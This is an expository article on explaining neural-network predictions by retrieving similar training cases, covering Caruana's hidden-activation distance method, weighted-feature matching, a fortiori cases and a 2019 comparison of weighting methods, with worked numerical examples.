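# Explaining a neural network's prediction by its nearest training examples, from Caruana's case-based method to word2vec

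## What it means to explain a prediction by similar training cases

Explanation by example explains a machine-learning model's prediction by showing other examples that the model treats as similar. These usually come from the model's training data, the inputs with known answers used to fit it. A program that classifies tumours might output "malignant" alongside a few earlier tumours with their confirmed diagnoses. As Lipton (2016) explains in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the new tumour is classified as malignant because to the model it "looks a lot like these other ...".

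The approach matters most for neural networks, because nobody can read the long chains of arithmetic behind their predictions as reasons. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, observed that most users are reluctant to rely on machine-learning products without some understanding of the logic behind the predictions. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, had already proposed using the trained model itself to measure which training cases most resemble the new one, and thought the method well suited to medicine.

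### Reasoning from earlier cases

Lipton notes that doctors often cite case studies to support a treatment they plan. Case-based reasoning, a research tradition in artificial intelligence, is built on the same habit. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing what one knows about it. In their first example, a physician examining a patient remembers another whom he treated two weeks before, and uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to decide on the new ones. They add that the patients must resemble each other in important symptoms, not in, say, hair colour. A physician makes this distinction without thinking, but a computer needs a measure of similarity that ranks symptoms above hair colour. Most of the technical work on explanation by example goes into finding such a measure.

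Full case-based reasoning has four steps: retrieve an old case, reuse its solution, revise that solution to fit the new circumstances, and retain the result. Dodge (2022), who argues against explanation by example in *Position*, points out that it stops after retrieval and reuse, so nothing adjusts the old case to fit the new one. Its cases also usually contain less information. Aamodt and Plaza expected a case to hold rich, structured information and would not have considered a list of feature values with a class label typical, but in work on neural networks a case is usually a single training example of that kind.

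### A small network and its activation vectors

Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, use the example of a network that predicts house prices. Suppose that it receives three numbers for each house: floor area, number of rooms and distance from the city centre. Between these inputs and the output lies a hidden layer, here with only two units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function $g$. A common choice of $g$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Unit $j$ therefore computes

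$$h_j(x) = g(w_{j1}x_1 + w_{j2}x_2 + w_{j3}x_3 + b_j).$$

The two results form the activation vector of house $x$, $h(x) = (h_1(x), h_2(x))$. An output unit computes a weighted sum of these two numbers and adds its own bias to get the predicted price.

The hidden layer's activation vector has two entries, so it gives every house a position on a plane, called the layer's representation space. Larger networks have hundreds of units in a layer and many layers. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) stresses that each layer induces its own space, so a claim that the network treats two examples as similar has to specify the layer.

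Training sets the weights. As Papernot and McDaniel (2018) describe it in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, the weights start as random numbers. The training program feeds in an example, compares the network's prediction with the known answer, works out how the error depends on each weight, and changes the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole training set many times. The trained house network consists entirely of eleven numbers, four for each hidden unit and three for the output unit, whether it was trained on a hundred sales or a hundred thousand.

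The network prices a new house in one pass of arithmetic with its weights. The weights may retain traces of particular examples, but the network never looks up a stored house. Anyone who wants to display similar houses must therefore have kept the training data separately and have the right to show it. Dodge considers both requirements drawbacks of the method, since some training sets are too large to search efficiently and others contain private records.

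### Nearest neighbours and how to measure nearness

The k-nearest-neighbours classifier, or k-NN, works the other way round. In its traditional form it has no training phase at all. It keeps the examples, and when a new input arrives (the query) it finds the $k$ stored examples at the smallest distance and returns the label that most of them carry. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives this rule with the Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points $a$ and $b$:

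$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

The main alternative is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The nearest neighbour is the one with the smallest Euclidean distance or the largest cosine similarity, depending on which measure is used.

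The nearest neighbour can depend on which of the two measures is used. Suppose the query house has the activation vector $(3, 4)$, and the training set contains house A at $(6, 8)$ and house B at $(4, 3)$. The Euclidean distance from the query to A is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and to B it is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$, so B is the nearest neighbour. The cosine similarity with A is $(18 + 32)/(5 \times 10) = 1$, and with B it is $(12 + 12)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$, so A is the nearest neighbour by this measure.

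The most similar house by either measure can have a different predicted price from the query. Suppose the output unit multiplies each activation by 50,000 and has no bias. The network then prices the query and house B at 350,000 each, but prices house A, the cosine match, at 700,000. If the output weights are instead 100,000 and 0, it prices the query at 300,000 and house B, the Euclidean match, at 400,000. These differences arise because both measures compare the activations without accounting for what the next layer does with them.

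One could also skip the network and measure distance on the raw inputs, comparing area with area and rooms with rooms. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey, pass on the objection that a search of this kind tells the user about the data and little about the model. Measuring between activation vectors brings the model in. *Interpretable Machine Learning* adds a useful piece of algebra here. If $h$ maps inputs to a learned space, then

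$$d_h(x, x') = \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$$

is itself a distance between the original inputs, only a learned one. That is the sense in which Caruana and colleagues could describe a trained network as a distance metric.

### Neighbours and prototypes

The literature has several names for the examples that such a search returns, and one of them, "prototype", causes confusion. A prototype is an example, or a learned vector, chosen to represent a group. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), another survey, calls finding a similar case and selecting a prototype "basically the same thing" apart from the similarity measure, but adds that prototype selection looks for a minimal subset that can represent the whole dataset. Papernot and McDaniel use "prototypes" for the training points nearest to a query and credit Caruana with pioneering the approach. Caruana's 1999 method is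 therefore often mistaken for a prototype method, although it retrieves individual cases.

A handwritten 4 whose top is almost closed could pass for a 9. Its nearest neighbours are likely to be other badly made 4s, perhaps with a 9 or two among them. A prototype of the class would be a plain, open 4, available in advance for every query. *Interpretable Machine Learning* lists as a drawback that neighbours may represent their class poorly. That can be an advantage for somebody who wants to know why the network's prediction for this 4 was uncertain, because a mixture of odd digits is informative about the region in which the query lies. Prototypes are better suited to giving an overview of a class or a dataset. According to Poché and colleagues, most methods select them without relying on the model.

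### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A k-NN classifier might label a tumour malignant because three of its five nearest stored tumours were malignant. The classifier used those five tumours to make the prediction, so they also explain it. *CogCBR*, a paper on a case-based system that screens patients' gait for neurodegenerative disease, makes the same point about case-based reasoning in general, that the retrieved cases are the explanation.

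With a neural network, a separate program searches for similar training cases after the network has produced its answer. Lipton calls this post-hoc explanation and sees a practical advantage in it, since it can explain an opaque model without giving up any accuracy. Keane and Kenny describe the two systems as twins, in which the network predicts the price of a house and a case-based system, working on the same data, retrieves similar houses to explain the prediction. This arrangement does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output.

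Dodge concludes from this that k-NN is one of the few models for which showing similar cases is sound, meaning that the explanation contains nothing but the truth. He conjectures that the practice is a bad idea for models unlike k-NN. The premise is right, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. "The network gives these two tumours similar activation vectors" can be true even if the prediction was made without looking up the older tumour. Whether a display misleads depends on what the viewer takes it to mean.

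### Three claims that a neighbour may seem to support

Suppose the tumour program shows only one earlier tumour, which was malignant. A doctor could conclude that the network represents the two tumours similarly, that the earlier tumour caused the prediction, or that the earlier diagnosis justifies the new one. Evidence for any one of these claims does little to support the other two.

The claim about representation is the most modest. If the search ran over activation vectors, the claim is true almost by construction, but only for the chosen layer and distance, as houses A and B show. It is also relative, since every query has a nearest neighbour, and Poché and colleagues warn that this neighbour may still be far away where training data are sparse. They also point out that if two examples both show red, round objects, a viewer may think the colour made them similar when the model relied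 on the shape. The model may also give two close inputs different labels, since a decision boundary can run between them.

Whether the earlier tumour caused the prediction depends on its effect on training. The direct test would be to remove that tumour from the data, retrain the network and see how much the output changes. The size of that change is the example's influence. Even the nearest example may have little influence if the training set holds thirty almost identical tumours, because the other twenty-nine push the weights the same way. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* therefore tests separately whether the nearest neighbour's label agrees with the network's prediction and what happens to the prediction after the neighbours are removed from the training set.

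Justifying an answer means explaining why it is a good one. Keane and Kenny adopt an earlier review's distinction between this and explaining how a system reached its answer, which the review calls transparency. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, write of presenting similar past examples "as justification for recommendations made", which is a strong claim. An earlier tumour supports a new diagnosis only if its own recorded diagnosis is correct and the features the two tumours share are relevant to the disease. The strength of that support also depends on what other comparable tumours turned out to be. Aamodt and Plaza mention legal systems that retrieve precedents to build arguments for both parties, whereas showing only the nearest case presents one side.

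Similar cases can fail to justify a prediction, as they sometimes did in a system that Dodge and his colleagues built to explain predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend. Its explanations gave the outcomes of identical people in the training set, for example that six of the ten individuals identical to Iliana had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted label, so the explanation contradicted the prediction. Some of those predictions may still have been right, because a model fitted to the whole dataset draws on more than a few exact matches, but the matches were not a reason to believe them.

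A network can also represent two inputs alike for a bad reason. *Interpretable Machine Learning* considers a set of mammograms in which some training images include a doctor's notes or a patient's ID. If a network relied on that text, scans with writing on them would lie close together in its hidden layer, and the nearest neighbours of one such scan would also have writing on them. These neighbours would accurately reflect the network's representation but give no medical support to the diagnosis. A radiologist who looked only at the tissue might well find the resemblance convincing.

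Lipton points out that a diagnostic model can help a doctor by presenting similar cases, even if they don't show how the model works, because the doctor can read the old records and judge for herself. The cases may then justify a diagnosis without explaining the network. Lipton also cautions that developers who tune post-hoc explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading.

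## Caruana's method: distance between hidden activations

Caruana and colleagues proposed their method with doctors in mind, in the proceedings of a 1999 medical informatics symposium. The method applies to models that do not work by comparing cases, such as neural networks and decision trees. Keane and Kenny report that Caruana's network predicted deaths from pneumonia, and that the work extended a system from a 1997 evaluation of machine-learning methods for that task.

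### From a trained network to a list of patients

In Keane and Kenny's account, the network version compares patients by the Euclidean distance between their hidden activation vectors. A program can do this in five steps:

1. Train the network on patients with known outcomes, then fix its weights.
2. Run every training patient $x_i$ through the finished network and store the activation vector $h(x_i)$ with the patient's record.
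3. Run the new patient $q$ through the network. The same pass gives both the prediction and the vector $h(q)$.
4. Compute the distance from $q$ to each stored patient, $d_i = \lVert h(q) - h(x_i) \rVert$.
5. Sort the patients by distance and show the records of the closest ones, with their outcomes.

The first two steps happen only once. With 10,000 training patients and 20 hidden units, the program would store 200,000 numbers and calculate 10,000 distances for each new patient, which is little work for a computer. If somebody retrains the network, the program has to recompute the stored vectors because they no longer match the hidden layer.

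The method uses the activation vectors only to rank the patients. The doctor sees the original records, but not which hidden units or symptoms put a particular patient at the top of the list.

Calling this network "single-layer" can be confusing, because the term often means a network with no hidden layer. Keane and Kenny call it a multilayer perceptron, their name for the older kind of network, which typically has an input layer, one hidden layer and an output layer. On that description, Caruana's network had one hidden layer, and the search compared activations in that layer alone. This makes the method simpler than it would be for a deep network. All the information that reaches the output passes through that layer, so nobody has to decide which layer to search or whether to combine several.

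### Why medicine

Caruana and colleagues said they chose medicine because doctors need to understand the predictions of complex models, and because their training and clinical practice make them good at interpreting cases. An earlier paper, *Case-Based Explanation for Medical Diagnostic Programs, with an Example from Gynaecology*, made a similar argument. It describes retrieving and displaying similar past cases as one of the most accountable ways for a machine to assist in diagnosis.

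Nugent and Cunningham point out that a similarity measure can contain a great deal of knowledge about its subject, and that simple case-based explanations assume the user has the same knowledge. A novice may not see why the retrieved case is relevant. An experienced physician can often work out why two patients of different ages are comparable, but her expertise only helps if the network's similarity measure resembles a clinical one. It may not, as the mammograms with writing on them illustrated.

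Showing cases also had an advantage over the main alternative of the time, which was to train a readable model, such as a set of rules or a small decision tree, to imitate the network. As Nugent and Cunningham explain, a small tree misses part of what the network does, and a more faithful tree soon becomes too large to read. They cite a 1998 study by Domingos, who tried to explain combinations of several models this way and found that the readable version kept only 60% of the accuracy gained by combining them. A list of similar patients is equally easy to read however complicated the network is. Nugent and Cunningham say this avoids the trade-off between readability and fidelity. That seems too generous, because the list stays readable by leaving out how the network arrived at the prediction.

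It was an open question whether doctors would find the retrieved patients helpful. According to Keane and Kenny, the 1999 paper discusses how cases might be used to explain predictions but reports no detailed results or user trial. Caruana returned to the subject in *Case-Based Explanation for Artificial Neural Nets* (2000), a six-page paper for a conference in Göteborg on neural networks in medicine and biology.

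Reviews of explanation methods regularly cite the 1999 paper as *the* work on case-based explanation. Keane and Kenny think a Korean group, which began weighting the input features at about the same time, did more complete work. They also found that few researchers had since pursued distances between hidden activations, perhaps because such distances seem less transparent than weights on named inputs.

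### The decision-tree version

A decision tree predicts by applying a series of tests to the input. A tree for pneumonia might first check whether the patient breathes more than 30 times a minute and then, depending on the result, whether she is over 65. Each sequence of results ends in a leaf, and every patient who reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction.

Olsson, Gillblad and colleagues, in *Explaining Probabilistic Fault Diagnosis and Classification using Case-based Reasoning*, describe how Caruana's idea applies to decision trees, whose leaves already contain similar cases. A program can explain a prediction without a distance formula by looking up the leaf that the new patient reached and showing the training patients who reached it too.

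These patients explain the prediction much more directly than a network's neighbours do. In an ordinary tree, the predicted risk is the proportion of training patients in the leaf who died. If the leaf contains 40 patients, of whom 6 died, the tree predicts a risk of 15%. Without one of the six patients who died, the prediction would fall to 5 in 39, or about 13%. The other training patients affect the prediction only indirectly, because the learning program used all the patients to choose the tree's questions.

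The tree's measure of similarity is cruder in other ways. All 40 patients count as equally similar, so the program needs another rule to choose which three or four to show. They may also differ widely on any feature the tree did not use to group them. A patient of 64 can end up in a different leaf from a patient of 66 who resembles her in every other respect. A network's hidden layer usually gives a graded ranking, although a small difference in the inputs can have a large effect there too.

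### A worked example

Take an invented network that estimates the risk of death from two measurements, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. Let $a$ be the patient's breathing rate and $b$ the patient's height. The two hidden units compute

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 10(a - 0.6)), \qquad h_2 = 0.1\,b.$$

The first unit's output is zero until the breathing rate passes 0.6, then rises steeply. The second unit's output rises slowly with height. The output unit adds the two activations to give a risk score. The new patient has $(a, b) = (0.70, 0.2)$, and the training data include patient A at $(0.58, 0.2)$ and patient B at $(0.71, 0.8)$.

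| | $a$ | $b$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Risk score | Distance from query, inputs | Distance from query, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.70 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.02 | – | – |
| Patient A | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Patient B | 0.71 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 1.18 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

On the raw measurements, A is by far the nearest neighbour, because A is exactly as tall as the new patient and breathes only slightly more slowly. In the hidden layer, B is nearer. A's breathing rate is just below where the first unit switches on, so the network gives A almost no risk. B is much taller, but height hardly affects the activations, and B's breathing rate is nearly the same as the new patient's. A search on the inputs would have returned A, a patient with a low risk score, to explain the new patient's high one.

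The example also shows why Keane and Kenny class the method as a *local* weighting, meaning that an input's importance depends on the query. Two patients of the same height with breathing rates of 0.30 and 0.50 have identical activation vectors, since the first unit is off for both. If their breathing rates are instead 0.65 and 0.85, the activation distance is 2. The difference in breathing rate is 0.20 in both cases, so a fixed weight on breathing rate would give the same distance each time. The activation distances differ because only the second pair of rates lies in the range where breathing rate affects the prediction.

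The first pair also shows that the activation distance is not a true metric on patients. Olsson and colleagues list the conditions a metric has to meet, and one is that only identical cases have a distance of zero. These two patients differ, yet the distance between them is zero. This is hardly a fault when the purpose is explanation, because the output unit receives the same numbers for both patients and cannot give them different scores.

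### What a short distance guarantees

With one hidden layer, activation distance has a definite relation to the prediction. Write $v$ for the list of output weights, which in the example is $(1, 1)$, and $s$ for the risk score. The bias is the same for every patient, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|s(q) - s(x)| = |v \cdot (h(q) - h(x))| \le \lVert v \rVert \, \lVert h(q) - h(x) \rVert.$$

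The scores of two patients can differ by at most the distance between their activation vectors multiplied by the length of the weight vector. For patient B, this limit is $1.41 \times 0.117 \approx 0.165$, and the actual difference is 0.16. So if the nearest patient is close enough, the network must have given that patient nearly the same score. Distance between raw inputs is a less reliable guide to similar scores, because the network can amplify a small difference in an input, as it does for patient A.

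This guarantee applies only to the network's score for the earlier patient, not to her outcome. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% will usually survive, and so will most of the patients near her in the hidden layer. If the nearest patient happened to die, the display would seem to contradict the prediction, even though a 10% risk means that about one in ten such patients dies. For predictions of risk, the outcomes of a larger group of neighbours are more informative than the outcome of the closest one.

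The inequality also implies only that examples a short distance apart have similar scores. Examples far apart can have similar scores too, which causes problems for the method.

### Units that count more than they should

Add a third hidden unit to the network,

$$h_3 = \max(0,\ 10(b - 0.6)),$$

which switches on for tall patients, and give it an output weight of zero. Its value is 0 for the new patient and for A, and 2 for B. No risk score changes, for these patients or for anybody else. But the distance from the new patient to B is now

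$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.06^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.00,$$

while the distance to A is still 1.00. A has become the nearest neighbour.

The display is now worse but more convincing. Before the change, the doctor saw a much taller patient and might have wondered what the two had in common. Now she sees a patient of the same height with almost the same breathing rate, so she has good reason to accept the match, even though the network gives A a score of 0.02 and the new patient 1.02.

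The problem doesn't require an output weight of exactly zero, which is unlikely in a trained network. If the third unit had a weight of 0.01, B's score would rise from 1.18 to 1.20 and A would still come first. The problem can also occur in a network with several outputs. If a network predicts both the risk of death and the length of the hospital stay, a hidden unit that affects only the length of stay would still help determine which patients appear as the explanation for the risk of death.

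Even when the output uses every unit, the ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the two-unit network, we can make the second unit 100 times larger, so that $h_2 = 10b$, and reduce its output weight from 1 to 0.01. The two changes cancel, so every prediction stays the same. The second activation is now 2 for the new patient and for A, and 8 for B, so the distance to B rises to about 6 and A is again the nearest. Two networks that make the same prediction for every possible patient can therefore produce different explanations for it.

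Duplicating a hidden unit has a similar effect. If five identical copies replace one unit, each with a fifth of its output weight, the predictions stay the same, but the unit's contribution to the squared distance becomes five times as large.

How badly this affects a network depends partly on its units. Many older networks used an S-shaped function that keeps every activation between 0 and 1. One cannot freely rescale such units, and none of them can add more than 1 to the squared distance. But Euclidean distance weights all units equally, so a unit that barely affects the output can still add as much as the most important one. Later methods correct for this by weighting each unit by its effect on the output.

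Olsson and colleagues raise a more general objection to comparing activations, that the measure is "not theoretically well-defined". Their alternative starts from a principle of interchangeability. Two cases are similar if leaving one of them out of the data leads to the same probabilities as leaving out the other. For a large dataset, one of the distances they derive from this compares the predicted probabilities of each class $c$:

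$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_c \left(p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x')\right)^2}.$$

This distance depends only on the model's output, so unused units, copies and changes of scale do not affect it. In the example it would always pick B. However, it ignores how the model reached the output. If the only classes are death and survival, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{2}$ times the difference in predicted risk. A young patient with a severe infection and an old patient with a mild one would count as identical if both had a risk of 10%, and a doctor would learn little from seeing one as the explanation for the other. The hidden layer can distinguish such patients, which is a good reason to search there even though the theory behind doing so is weaker.

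Simply adding the model's prediction for each neighbour to the display would expose some of the bad matches. *Can training data help radiologists to open deep learning black box?*, from the European Society of Radiology, proposes showing radiologists the annotated training cases near the current one in the model's feature space. It suggests including the original images, the true labels, the model's predicted labels and the density of neighbours in that region. A doctor who saw A's score of 0.02 next to the new patient's 1.02 would know that the network treats the two very differently, but she still would not see B, the patient she should have been shown.

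## Matching on weighted input features instead

A program can also look for similar cases among the original measurements, provided it knows how much each measurement should count. Biswas, Chakraborty and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid case-based reasoning system by cost-sensitive neural network for classification*, give the usual formula for the distance between a stored case $c$ and a query $q$:

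$$d_w(c,q) = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i\,(c_i - q_i)^2}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. For a category such as gender, the difference is 0 if the two cases match and 1 if they don't. Without weights, a patient's height would count as much as her breathing rate. A network trained on the same data has already learned which measurements help predict the outcome, so a program can take the feature weights from it.

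Chung-Kwan Shin, Sang Chan Park and their colleagues at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology worked on matching by weighted input features from 1999. They started with data on semiconductor yields and moved on to public datasets on breast cancer, credit applications, sonar signals and the fuel consumption of cars. *A Hybrid Approach of Neural Network and Memory Based learning* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2000) describes a system in which the feature weights connect a neural network to a store of past examples, and the most similar examples serve as the explanation. A doctor can object to a high weight on an input feature such as height, which would be hard to do for a hidden unit.

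The retrieved examples also affected the system's answer. Phetkaew, in a seminar review of the paper, reports that the system answered a classification query only if the neighbours' vote matched the network's prediction. For numerical queries, it averaged the network's and neighbours' predictions if they were close, and otherwise gave no answer. Users therefore never saw a set of neighbours that contradicted the prediction, but some queries went unanswered. The proportion of unanswered queries rose moderately with the number of irrelevant features, while the error rate stayed low.

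### Four weights from a trained network

The Korean group defined four ways to measure a feature's importance. The formulas below follow Biswas and colleagues and apply to a network with one hidden layer and one output. As before, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, $h_j$ is that unit's activation, and $v_j$ is its output weight.

**Sensitivity** is the average relative change in the prediction when the program sets a feature to zero. If $P(x)$ is the normal prediction for training case $x$, $P_i(x)$ the prediction with feature $i$ at zero, and $n$ the number of training cases, then

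$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \frac{|P(x) - P_i(x)|}{P(x)}.$$

**Activity** gives more weight to features that feed hidden units whose activations vary a lot over the training data:

$$A_i = \sum_j w_{ji}^2\, v_j^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x\big(h_j(x)\big).$$

**Saliency** uses only the connection weights. It is an estimate of how sharply the network's error curves as a weight changes:

$$\mathrm{Sal}_i = \sum_j w_{ji}^2\, v_j^2.$$

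**Relevance** multiplies each term by the variance of the weights entering the hidden unit:

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ji}^2\, v_j^2\, \mathrm{Var}_k(w_{jk}).$$

Sensitivity is the easiest to work out by hand. For example, a model might price houses, in thousands, as $P = 300a + 100r$, where $a$ is floor area and $r$ is number of rooms, both scaled from 0 to 1. Its training set has two houses.

| | $a$ | $r$ | Price | Price with $a = 0$ | Price with $r = 0$ |
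|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 280 | 40 | 240 |
| House 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 50 | 150 |

The sensitivity of floor area is $\tfrac{1}{2}(240/280 + 150/200) \approx 0.80$, and that of rooms is $\tfrac{1}{2}(40/280 + 50/200) \approx 0.20$.

Suppose a larger collection holds house C at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and house D at $(0.4, 0.5)$, and the query is $(0.6, 0.5)$. Without weights, D is nearer to the query, at a distance of 0.2 compared with 0.3 for C. With the sensitivities as weights, the distance to C falls to about 0.13 and the distance to D to about 0.18, so C becomes the nearest neighbour. This is an improvement because the model's predicted price for the query, 230, is closer to its prediction for C, 260, than to its prediction for D, 170.

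The result depends on which floor area is recorded as zero. Recording floor area as the difference from its average of 0.65, and adjusting the model to match, leaves every predicted price the same. But setting the feature to zero now gives each house the average floor area, which changes its predicted price by only 45. The sensitivity of floor area drops from 0.80 to 0.19, slightly below that of rooms.

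The formulas built on connection weights avoid this problem but have others. Suppose an input feeds two hidden units equally, and the output adds one unit and subtracts the other. If both units respond in the same way, the input has no effect on the prediction, but its saliency is still high because squaring the weights removes the minus sign. Relevance can instead be too low, because a unit that weights all its inputs equally has zero variance among those weights and drops out of the formula, however much it affects the output.

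According to Keane and Kenny, sensitivity and activity seemed to do best in the Korean tests, although the ranking varied between datasets. Other groups found that weights from a network improve a nearest-neighbour search. Zeng and Martinez, in *Feature Weighting Using Neural Networks*, weighted each feature by the strength of its connections and improved classification on 14 of 15 tasks. Biswas and colleagues addressed datasets in which one class is much rarer than the other, because a network trained on them mostly learns to recognise the common class. They made errors on the two classes count differently during training, then computed the same four weights, and report better results than with a standard network. These experiments measure how well the neighbours predict the answer, which is only indirect evidence that they explain the network.

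### One set of weights or a new set for each query

All four weights are global, so each feature has the same weight for every query. A single weight can't represent the effect of breathing rate in the pneumonia example, where it mattered only above a threshold. In *A local weighting method to the integration of neural network and case based reasoning*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2001) noted that their earlier weights were global and switched to local weights, which change with the query.

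Keane and Kenny report that local weights did much better than global ones in the group's later tests. However, the group trained its network to output a set of weights for each query instead of a prediction. This made the case-based system more accurate but did not help explain an existing predictive network.

Nugent and Cunningham found a way to get local weights from a trained model using only its predictions. Their program changes the query one feature at a time, adding noise to a number or replacing one category with another. It runs the network on each altered case until it has enough predictions to fit a linear model. The altered cases closest to the query have the most influence on the fit, so the linear model approximates the network's behaviour near the query. The size of each coefficient then becomes that feature's weight in a search of the real training data, and the user never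 sees the artificial cases.

Nugent and Cunningham tried this on a network that predicts blood alcohol level. One query was a man of 79 kg who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, with a predicted level of 26. The program retrieved a man of 70 kg who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. It also used the linear model to explain the difference, stating that drinking for longer and drinking less both lower the level.

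For a man who had drunk nothing, the program found that only the amount of alcohol mattered. Local weights are most useful in cases like this. Body weight affects blood alcohol only in people who have been drinking, but a global method has to give it the same importance for everyone.

The accompanying text is less reliable than it looks. In the first example, it omits the 9 kg difference between the two men as insignificant. In another, it attributes a level of 14 instead of 12 entirely to a 5 kg difference, although that man had drunk only 4.9 units, compared with 9.9 in the first example. One would expect body weight to matter more after more alcohol. The network, the linear model or the threshold for what to mention could be at fault, and a user cannot tell which.

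A local slope can also produce a poor match, because it describes only small changes around the query, and the nearest real case may be further away. Nugent and Cunningham describe how blood alcohol rises after drinking, reaches a maximum and then falls. At the maximum the slope is zero, so time would get almost no weight, and the program could retrieve somebody measured hours later, whose level had already dropped.

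### Cases that make the argument stronger

Suppose a program predicts that a woman who has drunk eight units of alcohol is over the legal limit for driving. The nearest case might be a similar woman who also drank eight units and was over the limit. A similar woman who was over the limit after only six units would be more persuasive, because whatever put her over the limit applies even more to the woman in the query. Such a case is called *a fortiori*, Latin for "with stronger reason", and lies between the query and the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. Nugent and Cunningham credit the idea to Doyle and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that these cases make more convincing explanations than the nearest neighbour.

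Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, link this to semi-factual explanations, which tell the user that the outcome would be the same even if something changed. In their example, a farmer learns that the grass yield would still be 23 tons if he doubled the fertiliser. An *a fortiori* case offers similar information, but with a real example.

The argument works only if the feature pushes the outcome in one direction. More alcohol always means a higher level, other things being equal. But a patient's temperature can be dangerous when it is either very high or very low, so a case with a more normal temperature may not support the prediction in the same way. Also, if another woman drank six and a half units and was under the limit, a program that looks only for supporting cases would never show her.

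### Weighting activations by what they contribute

Weighting can also repair the search over hidden activations. Instead of comparing the activations $h_j$, the program compares each unit's contribution to the output,

$$c_j(x) = v_j\,h_j(x),$$

which is the activation multiplied by its outgoing weight. The contributions and the bias add up to the network's score.

In the pneumonia network, a third hidden unit with an output weight of zero made patient A the nearest neighbour instead of patient B. The contributions of that unit are all zero:

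| | Activations | Contributions | Distance from query, activations | Distance from query, contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (1.0, 0.02, 0) | (1.0, 0.02, 0) | – | – |
| Patient A | (0, 0.02, 0) | (0, 0.02, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patient B | (1.1, 0.08, 2) | (1.1, 0.08, 0) | 2.00 | 0.12 |

B is the nearest neighbour again. Multiplying each activation by its output weight also removes the problem of scale, because a larger activation with a proportionately smaller weight gives the same contribution. A unit that affects only the predicted length of the hospital stay no longer influences which patients are used to explain the risk of death.

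Duplicated units still distort the distance, but they now count too little instead of too much. Five copies of a unit, each with a fifth of its output weight, together add $5 \times (1/5)^2 = 1/5$ as much to the squared distance as the single unit did, whereas before they added five times as much.

Contributions also keep information that is missing from the final score. Two patients with contributions of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ have the same score but are far apart in the search, whereas the distance between them would be zero under the measure that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

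This multiplication works for the last hidden layer. Activations in earlier layers pass through other non-linear units before they reach the output, so there is no single outgoing weight to use. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, estimate the contributions with techniques that researchers had developed to highlight the important pixels in an image. One of them, DeepLIFT, takes the difference between the network's output and its output for a reference input, and traces it back through the layers. The user has to choose the reference, which again raises the question of what zero should mean. Poché and colleagues describe another estimate from the same researchers, the gradient of the output multiplied by the input.

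### The 2019 comparison

Kenny and Keane, who also wrote the survey of twin systems, ran the first experiment comparing these weighting methods. They trained networks with one hidden layer on seven datasets, which covered the board game Connect-4, thyroid disease, nursery-school applications, incomes in the US census, credit defaults, bank marketing and breast cancer. They scored each weighting method by the fraction of test cases on which a k-NN search using it gave the same answer as the network.

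To make the weights matter, they chose datasets with many features, on which unweighted k-NN was less accurate than the network. They also removed the training cases that the network misclassified, so that the labels of the stored cases matched the network's predictions. Leaving those cases in lowered the agreement but hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

Three datasets had more than two classes and four had exactly two. Averaging the published scores separately for the two groups gives this:

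| Method | Weights | More than two classes (3 datasets) | Two classes (4 datasets) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted k-NN | none | 0.863 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| Sensitivity | global | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.944 |
| Perturbation (changes each input by 20%) | global | 0.926 | 0.966 | 0.949 |
| Connection weights | global | – | 0.954 | – |
| Nugent and Cunningham's local linear model | local | 0.898 | 0.960 | 0.933 |
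| Contributions, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | local | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.979 |
| Contributions, Integrated Gradients | local | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Contributions, DeepLIFT | local | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.990 |

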